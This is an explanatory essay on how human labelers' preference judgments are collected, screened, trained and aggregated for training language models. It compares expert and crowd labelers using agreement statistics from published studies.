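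Labelers who provide evidence know something that the designers don't. This may be a fact, such as whether a medication dose is correct. When labelers disagree about a fact, somebody is wrong, and a majority vote helps if their mistakes are independent. If each labeler is right 70% of the time, a majority vote of three is right 78% of the time, and a vote of eleven is right 92% of the time. Guidelines can remove this advantage while raising agreement, because if the designer writes a mistaken dose into them, all eleven labelers may repeat the error.

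The evidence may instead be about what a community thinks, for example whether people find a joke offensive. In that case a 5–5 split is the finding, and a majority vote would discard it. Coyne argues that agreement between labelers is the wrong check here, since an accurate picture of a divided community contains disagreement.

Labelers with authority get to decide because of who they are, much as a jury does. Coyne thinks labelers can have this authority only if the designers pick them at random or as a representative group and agree to be bound by their decisions. A 5–5 split is then a tied vote in which nobody has made a mistake, and the designers need a fair way to settle it. If the designers dropped the labelers who disagreed with them, they would no longer be bound by the labelers' decisions.

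Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension, meaning that labelers extend the designers' judgment, because of the researchers' own statement. He also finds the project inconsistent, because the researchers asked candidates which groups' sensitive speech they could identify, and that question makes more sense if labelers are there to provide evidence. This seems a little harsh, since Coyne allows that designers may want to follow a community's judgment, in which case labelers who extend the designers' judgment should follow it too. The bigger problem is that the researchers wrote the answer key for the test of sensitive content, so a candidate who understood a group better than they did could have lost marks for it.

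Guidelines often don't say whose standards labelers should apply. InstructGPT's labelers had to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". One labeler could judge this by company policy, another by their own conscience and a third by what most people think. Coyne suggests that this confusion may partly explain low agreement. A designer could avoid it with a question such as "Which best fits company policy?" or "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?"

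Clearer wording may not raise agreement much, as the descriptive group in Röttger and colleagues' experiment showed, but it would at least let the designer see what labelers disagree about.

### The case for a written standard

Prescriptive labeling lets outsiders see which standard the designer chose, but only if the developer publishes the guidelines, and most developers don't. Someone who reads in the guidelines that helpfulness comes first can object to that priority, whereas nobody can object to a preference that emerged from thousands of unexplained clicks.

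A common standard should also make the model behave more consistently. Without one, a model might write a fake restaurant review but refuse to write a fake hotel review, because labelers with different views happened to judge the responses to each kind of request. Users would find that arbitrary. Critics can reply that the value of consistency depends on the rule, and that a bad rule does more damage when every labeler follows it.

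Coyne also argues that if labelers extend the designers' judgment, the developer remains responsible for the result. A developer that says the labelers decided, but selected them for agreement and corrected them on hard cases, nominally gives away responsibility while keeping control. Coyne thinks developers have a legitimate interest in how their products talk, which is a good reason to let them settle the model's tone. He considers it a weaker reason to let them settle political controversies, where he worries that a few designers would be deciding for everybody else.

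### The case for keeping disagreement

If a strict rule makes five labelers record A when they prefer B, the data contain no trace of their preference. A designer who later changes their mind about the rule has to collect the labels again. Descriptive labeling preserves people's own views, provided that several people judge each pair and the designer stores their labels separately. InstructGPT collected only one label for most comparisons to save money, so its data couldn't show where labelers disagreed.

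A designer who keeps all the labels can still lose minority views when combining them. Suppose 100 people judge the restaurant pair, and 20 of them run small businesses. Eighteen of the business owners pick B, as do 20 of the other 80 people. A wins by 62 votes to 38, so under majority vote the final label is A, which doesn't show that most of the owners preferred B.

Older statistical methods can make this worse. Xu and Jurgens describe a family of models that assume one true label per item and treat disagreement as error. Given many pairs like this one, such a model would rate business owners as unreliable because their choices repeatedly differ from the "true" answer. Newer models are designed to predict what each labeler would choose, or what share of people would choose each response.

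A reward model that learns from all 100 votes would give A a lead of only ln(62/38), or about 0.5, which reflects the division much better than a unanimous label. But the developer then trains the language model to score highly, and A still scores higher. Users may therefore never see the minority view in a response, even though the data and the reward model include it.

A designer can give the minority more weight. In jury learning, a 2022 method that Coyne discusses, as do Xu and Jurgens, a model predicts how each labeler would vote, and the designer chooses the make-up of the jury. If half the jurors run small businesses, B gets (90% + 25%) / 2 = 57.5% of the vote and wins. Ouyang and colleagues similarly suggest that developers may want to give more weight to labelers from a minority group that the text disproportionately affects.

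Defenders of written standards can reasonably reply that picking the jury decides whose preferences win, just as writing the priority order does. Keeping disagreement lets the designer make that choice later and revise it more easily, but the designer still has to make it. Some disagreement is also just carelessness, and group labels are a crude guide to what people think. Xu and Jurgens report that demographic information may improve predictions only a little, and that few datasets record who the labelers were.

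Ouyang and colleagues also raise the possibility of training models that different groups can adapt to their own preferences. This would work better for disagreements about tone than for the disagreement over the restaurant pair. If some users can choose a model that writes fake reviews, those reviews harm restaurant owners whichever model the owners use.

Coyne recommends using different protocols for different questions. Designers could settle style themselves, ask knowledgeable people about facts, survey a community about offensiveness, and let a representative group decide how the model handles political controversies. This is better than asking one group of labelers to do everything, but Coyne acknowledges that it leaves open what to do when the answers conflict. In the restaurant pair, even if everyone agreed that A is more helpful and B is more honest, the designer would still have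 to decide which matters more.

Some developers have made that choice after labeling. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) notes that Anthropic's 2022 team collected comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness separately, then adjusted how much each set counted. For Llama 3 (2024), Meta experimented with the mix of examples to balance refusals against unsafe answers. Separate labeling may well raise agreement, because labelers no longer have to make the tradeoff. But the values that decide the hard cases are then built into a weighting that labelers may never see and that agreement rates don't measure.

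### What developers disclose

Chalkidis surveyed public documents for six families of language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, up to August 2025. He asked who chose the objectives and how developers ranked conflicting ones, along with eight other questions about the data. In half the cases he found no statement of who chose the objectives. He infers that development teams usually chose them on behalf of their companies.

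All six families rely on some version of helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness, which an Anthropic team proposed in 2021. That agreement is less informative than it sounds, because people who accept all three still disagree about the restaurant pair. Chalkidis found that developers rarely explain how to rank the three. The only priority order he reports for training comparisons is from InstructGPT, whose team was also the only one to share its guidelines as a full document. Meta told Llama 2 labelers to put harmlessness first on problematic prompts, but that instruction was for writing example responses.

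The newer documents contain less detail. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI mentions training the model to follow its safety policies, but Chalkidis found no account of how labelers should rank competing goals. Anthropic's documentation for Claude 4 describes the general tasks of its data workers and names outside platforms as responsible for managing them. For Llama 4, Meta describes a mix of human data from vendors and synthetic data. Coyne's 2026 review of the research literature similarly concludes that technical reports often explain their labeling choices only partially, implicitly or not at all.

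The companies may have detailed guidelines but not discuss them because they regard them as trade secrets. Chalkidis thinks other reasons for the silence matter more, including a shift of attention to reasoning and tool-using systems, and the growing use of feedback from AI models in place of human labels.

AI feedback still depends on the designer's choices. In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method for AI feedback, a language model judges responses by a list of principles that somebody has to write. Coyne argues that these principles are often specific enough to reflect their writers' preferences, more so than a bare instruction to avoid harm. In a 2024 experiment, Anthropic and outside researchers trained a model on principles drawn from about 1,000 US adults. According to Chalkidis, this model showed less social bias on many measures than one trained on Anthropic's own list. As of his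 2025 update, he had not seen any of the major developers routinely use this kind of public participation.

### Auditing a finished dataset

When developers don't publish their guidelines, researchers can try to infer them from the labels. In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) drew up seven categories of values from the philosophical literature and sorted 6,501 examples from Anthropic's public preference dataset into them. They then trained a classifier on those examples and ran it on the whole dataset and two others. People checked 500 of its classifications and judged 84% correct.

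About 68% of the hand-sorted examples fell under seeking information or gaining knowledge, and only 3% under justice and rights. Obi and colleagues conclude that such datasets underrepresent social and civic values. But their categories mostly follow what the user asked about. A question about where to get a flu shot counts as information seeking, and one about losing ten pounds counts as well-being. The results are therefore useful as a description of the conversations, but they don't show what labelers rewarded. A model may still handle questions of justice badly if it has seen few of them.

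In the classifier's results, knowledge accounted for 33.84% of the chosen texts and 33.71% of the rejected ones, and justice and rights for 1.76% of both. If labelers had strongly favored either value, its shares should differ. The shares may be similar partly because the two texts in a pair share the same conversation up to the final response, and the classifier read at most 128 tokens (words or pieces of words). If it read from the beginning, it would often have missed the final response, the only part that differed.

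In their own reading, the researchers found that some of the chosen responses went along with hostile requests, including one about making society less beneficial to women. This is closer to a value judgment, but even this is hard to interpret without the rejected response, which may have been worse.

The audit also depends on its authors' guidelines. Five researchers sorted the same 200 examples and reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.85 after several rounds of discussion about the categories, which is strong evidence that they applied the scheme consistently. People using a different scheme might have agreed just as well and found different values in the same data.

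A better audit would look for what distinguishes the preferred response from the rejected one in each pair. Coyne mentions Inverse Constitutional AI, in which a language model tries to extract the principles behind a set of human labels. Given enough pairs like the fake restaurant review, this method might recover "helpfulness first" from one dataset and "harmlessness first" from another. It still couldn't distinguish labelers who held those priorities themselves from labelers who were following instructions, because both would produce the same labels.

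## Choosing between expert and crowd labelers

Crowd labelers, recruited from the general public through online marketplaces, are cheap and plentiful. Experts cost more, but protocol designers usually expect them to agree with each other more often and make fewer mistakes. The evidence for this is mixed, partly because researchers use the word "expert" for two different kinds of people.

A subject expert knows the topic of the responses but may be new to labeling, like a pharmacist on her first day of judging answers about medicines. A task expert has practice in labeling and knows the guidelines well but may never have studied the topic. Task training should raise agreement on most topics because it teaches people to apply the same standard. Subject knowledge can raise or lower agreement.

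### How subject knowledge changes agreement

Suppose a user who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks what to take for a headache. Response A is friendly, well organized and recommends ibuprofen. Response B is curt and recommends acetaminophen. Ibuprofen makes bleeding more likely in people on warfarin, so ten pharmacists should all pick B. Ten members of the public may be able to judge only the style. If seven pick A and three pick B, 24 of the 45 pairs of labelers agree, or 53%.

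The public could also agree often and be wrong. If A is so much better written that nine of the ten pick it, their pairwise agreement rate is 80%, and the reward model learns to prefer the dangerous answer.

Suppose two responses to a warfarin user with a headache both recommend acetaminophen, but only the curt one warns that taking it daily for a long time can also strengthen warfarin's effect. Most of the public may see two sound answers and pick the friendlier one. Pharmacists notice the missing warning and may split over whether it matters for a single headache, and so agree less than the public. Specialists may also disagree because they were trained in different schools. Two therapists, for example, might disagree about whether a grieving user needs advice or only a listener.

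You would therefore expect specialists to agree most on content they can check. The near-perfect agreement on the mostly factual criteria in *MKA* fits this. Lv and colleagues' dataset of research reports shows a weaker pattern in the same direction, with a kappa of 0.476 for science and technology and 0.371 for daily life.

### The Baichuan test

An appendix to *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) describes a test in which Baichuan, a Chinese AI company, had two groups label the same pairs of responses. The company's staff chose 209 prompts on subjects including general knowledge, logic and mathematics, and one of its older models wrote two responses to each. The expert group consisted of highly educated internal labelers who had completed several rounds of labeling training. The external group came from the general public. For each pair, a group could label the first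 response better than, worse than or the same as the second.

The two groups gave the same label to 70% of pairs and picked opposite sides on only 4.5%. In the other 25.5%, which made up about 85% of the disagreements, one group saw a difference and the other didn't. When Yan and colleagues counted only pairs with a preference, the groups matched on 77% and picked opposite sides on 6.5%. The remaining 16.5% must be pairs that one group called equal. Without those, the groups picked the same side about 92% of the time (77 / 83.5).

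The paper's main text calls the internal group "domain experts", but the appendix describes task experts, so the test is weak evidence about the effects of subject knowledge. Yan and colleagues also don't report how often people within each group agreed, so you can't tell which group was more consistent.

They then had an AI system, built mainly on GPT-4, label 85 pairs. It matched the expert group on 64% of them and the public group on 44%. The staff had chosen these pairs, focusing on ones where the two groups had disagreed, so the figures don't describe all 209. The main text nevertheless compares the 64% with the 70% from the full set, which makes AI labelers look further from the experts than the public was.

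The 20-point gap, equal to 17 pairs, comes entirely from pairs on which the groups differed, because wherever they agreed, the AI matched both or neither. But the sample is hard to interpret because the experts differed from both the AI and the public in 9% of cases. If this figure refers to the same 85 pairs, the three percentages together imply that the two human groups agreed on at least 62% of them, which is odd for a sample chosen for disagreement.

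A label that agrees with GPT-4's may still be wrong, because trained labelers and a model that learned from other trained labelers' choices may favor the same kind of answer. The test is reasonable evidence that expert and crowd labelers differ consistently, but weak evidence that the experts were right.

### Earlier comparisons of crowds and experts

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's researchers labeled about 320 comparisons and agreed with their crowd workers on about 63% of them. Ouyang and colleagues reported higher agreement among InstructGPT's contractors that year, at 72.6%, and cited 73% agreement between researchers in an earlier project on summaries.

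The Anthropic team let workers rely largely on their own intuitions and vetted them on the quality of their writing, not their labels. It told them that "lying isn't helpful" but didn't expect much fact-checking, and the workers often preferred responses with links that didn't work.

The 63% may still understate the quality of the crowd's labels. The team's reward model was several points less accurate on these comparisons than on the full test set, so the researchers suspected that they had drawn a poor sample. The workers had also written the prompts and knew what they wanted, while the researchers had to guess, so some of the disagreement may be the researchers' error.

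One of the paper's examples shows a mistake that crowd labelers can pass on to a reward model. A user asks how the US presidential election works. In one response, the assistant admits that it doesn't know. The other response explains the Electoral College confidently but gives the total number of electors as 270, the number needed to win, instead of 538. Anthropic's reward models, trained on the crowd's choices, scored the confident answer much higher. The researchers wrote this pair by hand, so it may not resemble the training data. A labeler with no expertise in political science could catch the error by looking up the number.

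In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared six models' answers to 80 questions. The study counts them as experts because of their education, though nothing suggests that each judged only their own field. The much-cited figure of 81% agreement on first answers excludes tie votes. With ties included, agreement was 63%.

The same study sampled 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where anyone can compare two models. The students and the website's users judged different questions, so the study allows only an indirect comparison, through each group's agreement with GPT-4. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with the students 66% of the time on first answers and with the public 64% of the time. That similarity is only mild evidence against a large gap between the two groups, because the public chose its own questions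 and compared a wider range of models.

*Chatbot Arena* (2024), a later paper on the website, compares experts with users on the same pairs. Experts judged a random sample of 160 contests between GPT-4-Turbo and one of two weaker models. They agreed with the original users on 72% to 83% of contests, depending on the expert and the opponent, and with each other on 79.4% for one opponent and 89.8% for the other. The paper attributes most of the gap between the two rates to users making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. This is the best direct evidence that experts catch things a crowd misses, but the gap is only 5 to 10 points. As in Anthropic's data, the users had written the prompts, so an expert could have missed what the user wanted.

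Crowds have looked worse on longer, open-ended text. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation methods, cites a 2021 study by Karpinska and colleagues of how Mechanical Turk workers judge such text as a case in which telling human from machine writing required experts such as English teachers. Mechanical Turk results can also change from one run to the next. *The Next Chapter* (2023), a study of machine-written stories, reports quite different results from the same pilot run there at different times, and describes this as consistent with Karpinska and colleagues' findings.

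The survey also cites a 2021 study by Clark and colleagues, in which Mechanical Turk workers tended to judge text more by its form than its content. The public might judge the friendly answer about ibuprofen the same way.

### What task training adds

*ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) offers a cleaner test of task expertise, because both groups of labelers worked from the same written instructions. Trained political science students and Mechanical Turk workers classified tweets and news articles by relevance, topic, stance and framing. Two students gave the same label about 79% of the time, and two crowd workers about 56%. The crowd workers had been screened for quality, and all had Amazon's "Masters" status and an approval rate above 90%.

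This suggests that training can greatly increase agreement without any change to the guidelines. But the study also used the students' labels as the correct answers, so it can't show whether training made the students more accurate or only taught them the researchers' reading of the categories.

More recent work also finds low agreement between crowd workers and trained coders. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), crowd workers labeled texts from 14 published papers, and their labels had a mean Krippendorff's alpha of 0.199 with those of the original human coders. Language models reached 0.329, which is also low. The task was again classification rather than preference labeling.

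Training doesn't always produce high agreement. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026) taught 24 language students a theory of how speakers express feelings and judgments. The students practiced for a semester but did not reach high agreement when they labeled sentences from talks. Most were not native English speakers, and the class had no time for pairs of labelers to discuss their disagreements. The categories also overlap, so the theory itself may allow two reasonable answers.

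### Agreement between specialists in 2025 and 2026

Subject specialists today often agree with each other no more than trained contractors did in 2022. The graders in *GDPval*, professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, reached 71% agreement. That figure includes half credit for cases where one grader chose a side and the other called a tie, so the graders probably gave identical verdicts less than 71% of the time.

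Medicine has a larger dataset in HealthBench, a 2025 OpenAI benchmark that includes physicians' verdicts on whether a response meets a given criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 60,896 of these verdicts from 186 physicians and found disagreement in 22.5% of cases. The 77.5% agreement rate is less impressive after accounting for chance. Physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so chance agreement was 0.77² + 0.23² = 0.65, and kappa was only about 0.37.

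Three smaller studies from 2026 had experts give scores:

- *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026) had pairs of experts rate conversations for skill in conflict resolution and project management, after several rounds of practice and discussion.
- *What Users Cannot See* (2026) had two experts rate emotional support on three qualities, which it calls Soothe, Reframe and Endorse.
- *MedSkillAudit* (2026) had two experts grade 75 add-on skills for medical research agents, without first settling how to use the scale.

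| Source | Specialists' task | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Borgohain and Mariathas | Whether a medical response meets a criterion | 77.5%; kappa about 0.37 |
| *GDPval* | A model's work against a professional's | 70.8%, with half credit for a tie |
| *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* | Conflict resolution and project management | Kappa 0.45 to 0.64 |
| *What Users Cannot See* | Emotional support, 60 items | Weighted kappa 0.80, 0.69 and 0.40 |
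| *MedSkillAudit* | Rank of medical research skills | Same rank 37.3%; weighted kappa 0.27 |

The rows use different tasks and measures, so they don't form a ranking. But in *What Users Cannot See*, the same two people agreed well on Soothe and poorly on Endorse, so their expertise alone can't explain either result. With 60 items, the estimate for Endorse is also very uncertain (0.04 to 0.64).

Agreement also depends on the quality of the responses. In *GDPval*, graders agreed most about the less capable models, whose work was easier to tell from a professional's. Agreement is therefore likely to fall as models improve, even if the same specialists do the grading.

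### Why specialists disagree

The HealthBench paper lists many possible reasons for physicians' disagreement, including different specialties, tolerance for risk and views on how to talk to patients. Borgohain and Mariathas tested some of these. They found that a few harsh graders didn't explain the disagreement. Consistent differences between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and removing the votes of seven unusual physicians changed the disagreement rate by 0.06 points. Physicians didn't agree more when they seemed to be grading within their own specialty, but the researchers had to infer specialties from the cases each physician received, so they could easily have missed an effect.

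Missing information mattered more. In a separate process, physicians had tagged prompts by the kind of uncertainty they contained:

| Kind of uncertainty | Cases with disagreement |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| The medicine itself is uncertain | 13.4% |
| The prompt lacks context or is ambiguous | 28.0% |

Physicians can agree that nobody knows the best treatment and that a response should say so. But if a prompt omits an important detail, each physician may imagine a different patient. Pharmacists judging the second headache pair would have this problem, because the user doesn't say whether the headache is a one-off or happens every day. Adding that detail might raise agreement more than hiring better pharmacists would.

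The result comes from existing prompts rather than an experiment, so the vague prompts may also have come with harder criteria. The tags explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

Borgohain and Mariathas attribute 81.8% of the variation in verdicts to the individual case and treat it as noise in physicians' judgment. This figure overstates the noise because it includes real differences between responses that physicians agree on. With yes-or-no verdicts, the variance due to disagreement is half the rate at which two physicians disagree. Here, disagreement accounts for about 0.11 of the total variance of 0.18, or 61%.

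Some of this noise may come from physicians being inconsistent in their own judgments. No physician graded the same HealthBench case twice, but Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists reread their own slides. For atypia, a borderline diagnosis, they repeated their earlier reading only 53% of the time. Collecting more labels per pair would average out this inconsistency, but it wouldn't resolve a disagreement between two schools of therapy.

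### When specialists agree and are wrong

High agreement between specialists is better evidence of accuracy than high agreement between people guessing from style, but it can still mislead. Suppose pharmacists pick the better response 95% of the time, except on the 10% of pairs that depend on an outdated rule they all learned as students. On those pairs, they apply the old rule and pick the worse response 95% of the time. Two pharmacists would agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of pairs. The simple formula for estimating accuracy from agreement would give 95%, but their actual accuracy is 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 86%. Adding more pharmacists from the same schools would not reveal the problem.

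An extreme case of shared training is one model labeling the same texts twice. When Gilardi and colleagues made ChatGPT's output less random, two runs agreed 97% of the time on average, compared with 79% for the students. Yet ChatGPT's accuracy, measured against the students' labels, ranged from 59% to 83% across four sets of texts on the simple question of whether a text was relevant. Agreement and accuracy were only modestly correlated (r = 0.36). People differ from each other more than two runs of one model do, so specialists should be less prone to agreeing on wrong labels.

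Experts may also not be firmly committed to their choices. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, the graduate students saw GPT-4's judgment whenever it differed from their own. They called it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%. Seeing the judgment may have helped them notice errors they had missed, or it may have led them to abandon correct answers.

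Some projects treat one expert's labels as correct by definition. Imamovic and colleagues used a single senior researcher's labels for 440 sentences as the standard. This is convenient, and she may well be right more often than the students. But agreement between experts can't be measured with only one expert, and any consistent errors she makes become part of the standard.

A fairer check requires evidence from outside the group. For facts, the designer can compare the specialists' choices with a current reference work. For matters of professional judgment, the designer can recruit specialists who trained elsewhere and measure agreement again. If it drops sharply, the original agreement probably reflected a shared school of thought.

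### When specialists repay their cost

Specialists are worth paying for when enough pairs have a difference that only they can see. For other pairs, combining several cheap labels can often give the same result. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) shows this for hate speech in German TikTok content. An independent expert relabeled 120 items without seeing the crowd's answers and matched the crowd's majority on 88.3% of them, and on 96.3% of those where the crowd was unanimous. The expert's average kappa with individual crowd workers was 0.65, compared with 0.47 between workers, which suggests that the expert was less erratic than a typical worker. Taking the workers' majority vote removes much of that difference.

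The useful comparison is therefore between one specialist and as many crowd labels as the same money buys. Let s be the share of pairs whose difference only a specialist can see. Suppose a specialist picks the better response with probability p on every pair. The crowd's majority is right with probability M on ordinary pairs and L on specialist pairs. The specialist gives more correct labels if:

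p > (1 − s) × M + s × L, which means s > (M − p) / (M − L)

If p = 0.85 and each crowd labeler is also right 85% of the time on ordinary pairs, a majority of three is right 94% of the time, and a majority of nine over 99%. On specialist pairs, crowd labelers may guess, in which case L is 50% however many vote. Style may instead mislead them, as with the friendly answer about ibuprofen. If each is right only 30% of the time, a majority of nine is right only 10% of the time, so adding votes lowers accuracy.

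| Cost of one specialist label | Break-even share if the crowd guesses | Break-even share if style misleads the crowd |
|---|---|---|
| 3 crowd labels | 20% | 12% |
| 9 crowd labels | 29% | 16% |

So a specialist who costs nine times as much as a crowd labeler is worth hiring once roughly one pair in six to one pair in three depends on specialist knowledge. These thresholds are illustrative and probably too high, because they assume that crowd labelers make independent mistakes on ordinary pairs. If crowd labelers share biases on those pairs too, nine votes are worth less and the thresholds fall. The thresholds rise if crowd labelers can look things up, because they can then catch errors like a wrong number of electors without a specialist.

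To estimate s, a designer can have specialists judge a random sample of a few hundred pairs and write down what decided each choice. Crowd labelers judge the same pairs with time to search. A pair counts toward s if the specialist's reason is a checkable point that the crowd labelers didn't find. Counting every disagreement between the groups would overestimate s, because specialists often disagree with each other too.

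The share will vary by topic, so the designer should apply the rule to each topic separately. If a tenth of a general dataset concerns medicines, s may be well below every threshold in the table for the whole dataset but above all of them for the medical prompts. At *GDPval*'s average of $86 in estimated wages per review, having three pharmacists judge all 1,000 pairs in such a dataset would cost $258,000, while having them judge only the 100 medical pairs would cost $25,800.

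## Screening and training labelers

After recruiting labelers, a designer can test them, train them and check their work. OpenAI's early projects suggest that these steps matter a lot. In 2019, outsourced labelers agreed with the researchers not much more often than chance would predict. A year later, a closely managed team agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. But most of these steps compare labelers' answers with answers the designers chose, so they can either correct mistakes or override preferences, as written guidelines can.

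Feedback can raise a labeler's agreement with researchers by correcting her mistakes, which makes her more accurate, or by teaching her their taste, which doesn't. Suppose a tenant asks for an email to their landlord about heating that has been off since Monday. Response A is friendly and fluent but says the heating failed on Tuesday. Response B is blunt but gets the day right. A new labeler picks A because she didn't notice the wrong day. If the researchers point it out, she will probably check such details on the next pair. Now suppose both emails get the day right, and she prefers the friendly one while the researchers prefer the blunt one. The same kind of feedback teaches her to pick blunt emails.

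### Qualification tests

A qualification test changes who does the labeling, not how anyone judges. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues selected labelers from a larger pool using four criteria:

- how often candidates agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive, meaning likely to provoke strong negative feelings
- how closely their rankings of several responses matched the researchers' rankings
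- how well they wrote responses to sensitive prompts, on a seven-point scale that the researchers applied
- which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable judging sensitive speech about.

OpenAI screened labelers for InstructGPT on four criteria. It set soft cutoffs of 75% agreement with researchers on flagging sensitive speech and on ranking model outputs, and a soft cutoff of 6 out of 7 for the quality of labelers' written responses to sensitive prompts. The fourth criterion was a question with no right answer, which asked labelers for which topics or cultural groups they were comfortable identifying sensitive speech. OpenAI couldn't legally hire by demographic group, so the researchers used this question to assemble a team that could recognize sensitive content in many areas. They made the final selection subjectively.

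A cutoff screens candidates reliably only if the test itself is reliable. The table shows the chance of scoring at least 75% on tests of two illustrative lengths, for candidates whose long-run agreement with the researchers is 65%, 73% or 80%.

| Long-run agreement | Passes with 20 comparisons | Passes with 100 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 25% | 2% |
| 73% | 54% | 37% |
| 80% | 80% | 91% |

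The short test passes a quarter of the weakest candidates and fails a fifth of the strongest. The middle row matches the 73% agreement between researchers in OpenAI's earlier summary project, described in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). If a test were as hard as that project's comparisons, a candidate who agreed with the answer key as often as another researcher would fail the longer version more than half the time. A designer should therefore find out how often the people who wrote the answer key agree with each other before setting a pass mark.

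### Practice with feedback

Stiennon and colleagues first compared many summaries of Reddit posts themselves. They then hired a few labelers to do the same and discussed the disagreements before drafting instructions for a larger group. New labelers were paid to practice on a shared set of comparisons. For some of these, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept labelers who met minimum standards for speed and agreement with the researchers' own choices.

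The instructions listed six qualities of a good summary, roughly in order of importance, but gave no firm rules for trading them off. Labelers would learn to make these tradeoffs "through practice and feedback on our website". This is realistic, because people often recognize a good tradeoff more easily than they can describe it, but it also means that nobody can learn the full standard from the guidelines alone.

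Telling labelers the reason for a choice matters as much as telling them the answer. Suppose researchers prefer a blunt email to a friendly one because the friendly one gives the wrong day. A labeler who learns only which email they preferred might conclude that she should favor blunt emails, or short ones. If they also tell her about the wrong day, she is more likely to learn to favor accuracy.

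Requiring labelers to reach a minimum score after practice combines training with selection, which makes it hard to tell how well the training worked. If five of ten candidates match the researchers 65% of the time and the other five 80%, the average is 72.5%. Dismissing the weaker five raises it to 80%, even if nobody has learned anything. To measure learning, a designer would have to test the same people before and after practice, using new comparisons in the second test so that they can't rely on remembered answers. The minimum speed could also work against the training, since checking an email against its prompt takes time.

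### Known-answer questions and shared items

Labelers who did well in practice may later get tired or start to rush. One way to detect this is to mix in questions for which the designer already has an answer. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes how Scale AI, a company that supplies labelers, did this for OpenAI. Scale taught the task to a small group of trusted labelers and collected items on which several of them agreed. It then mixed these items into its freelancers' work, tracked each person's results and removed those who did badly.

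Known-answer questions are good at catching people who click at random. They are less useful for telling careful labelers from average ones, because items that several people agree on tend to be easy. They also work only if labelers can't recognize them. Scale's test items came from OpenAI's original model, so as training changed the model's writing, the real items began to look different from the test items. If the answer depends on taste, as with the two accurate emails, the question penalizes people for honest preferences.

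Stiennon and colleagues drew 10% to 20% of each labeler's comparisons from a shared pool, while most other comparisons went to one person. The shared items let the team measure agreement between labelers and show them where they had differed from others. The researchers also occasionally labeled comparisons themselves.

It takes a surprising number of checks to judge one person. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, use a model in which a labeler judges a share η of pairs carefully and guesses on the rest. Their probability of matching an expert is then

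(1 + c × η) / 2

where c measures how strongly the expert's preferences and the labeler's careful judgments point the same way. If they match on 73% of pairs when the labeler is always careful, c is 0.46. A labeler who guesses on one pair in five would still match the expert on 68.4%. Telling these two labelers apart with a 5% chance of error either way would take about 1,050 checks.

Liu and colleagues calculated how many checks per labeler an ideal test would need on real preference data. Even under optimistic assumptions, it needed roughly 100 to 500 on three of four datasets, because most pairs in those three had no clear winner. If a labeler makes 1,000 comparisons a week, an expert would have to repeat a large part of the work. They point out that a company that could afford this might as well have the experts do the labeling.

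One proposal is to show labelers some pairs twice and check whether they repeat their choices. Suppose careful labelers do so 90% of the time. Someone who guesses on one pair in five would then repeat 82% of their choices, and about 200 repeated pairs would be enough to detect the difference. But the 68% repeat rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* suggests that people may be much less consistent. If that rate is typical of careful labelers, someone who guesses on one pair in five would repeat 64.4% of their choices, and telling the two apart this way would take more checks than comparing their choices with an expert's.

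Consistency is also weak evidence of validity. A labeler who always picks the longer email will pass every repeat test. Swapping the order of the responses in the repeat would at least expose someone who always picks the one on the left.

### Paying labelers for quality

Stiennon and colleagues paid labelers by the hour rather than per comparison. This removes one reason to rush, but it doesn't reward more care than labelers need to keep the job. Liu and colleagues analyze two kinds of bonuses based on monitoring results. One pays a fixed amount to anyone who scores above a threshold, and the other pays in proportion to the score.

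The analysis compares proportional pay and a threshold bonus with an ideal in which the employer can see exactly how careful a labeler is. With n checked items, the employer's loss relative to that ideal shrinks in proportion to 1/n under proportional pay and 1/√(n log n) under a threshold bonus. Going from 100 to 400 checks would therefore cut the loss to about 25% of its earlier size under proportional pay and 44% under a threshold bonus. These are theoretical long-run rates, so they don't show that real labelers would respond this way.

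In the model, labelers choose only how much care to take, but real labelers can also choose what to aim for. If the bonus depends on matching an expert, a labeler who prefers the friendly email but expects the expert to prefer the blunt one will earn more by picking the blunt one. The bonus would then raise agreement by paying labelers to hide their preferences. Bonuses for self-consistency avoid this problem, but labelers can earn them by following a simple rule.

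### Discussing disagreements

Labelers on the summary project could discuss difficult comparisons in a shared chat room, attend office hours and sometimes talk to the researchers by video. The researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest kind of pair and about 80% of the time on the easiest, but about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed.

The 95% isn't comparable to the other figures because the researchers discussed their choices. If two people judge the emails separately and both pick B, each choice is some evidence that a third careful reader would pick B. If they talk first, the second choice may add no evidence. One researcher may have pointed out the wrong day, which would be an improvement, or one may have deferred to a more senior colleague. Two people who settled every dispute with a coin toss would agree 100% of the time. The formula from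 the first section would convert 95% agreement into 97% accuracy, but it assumes independent choices, so it doesn't apply after discussion.

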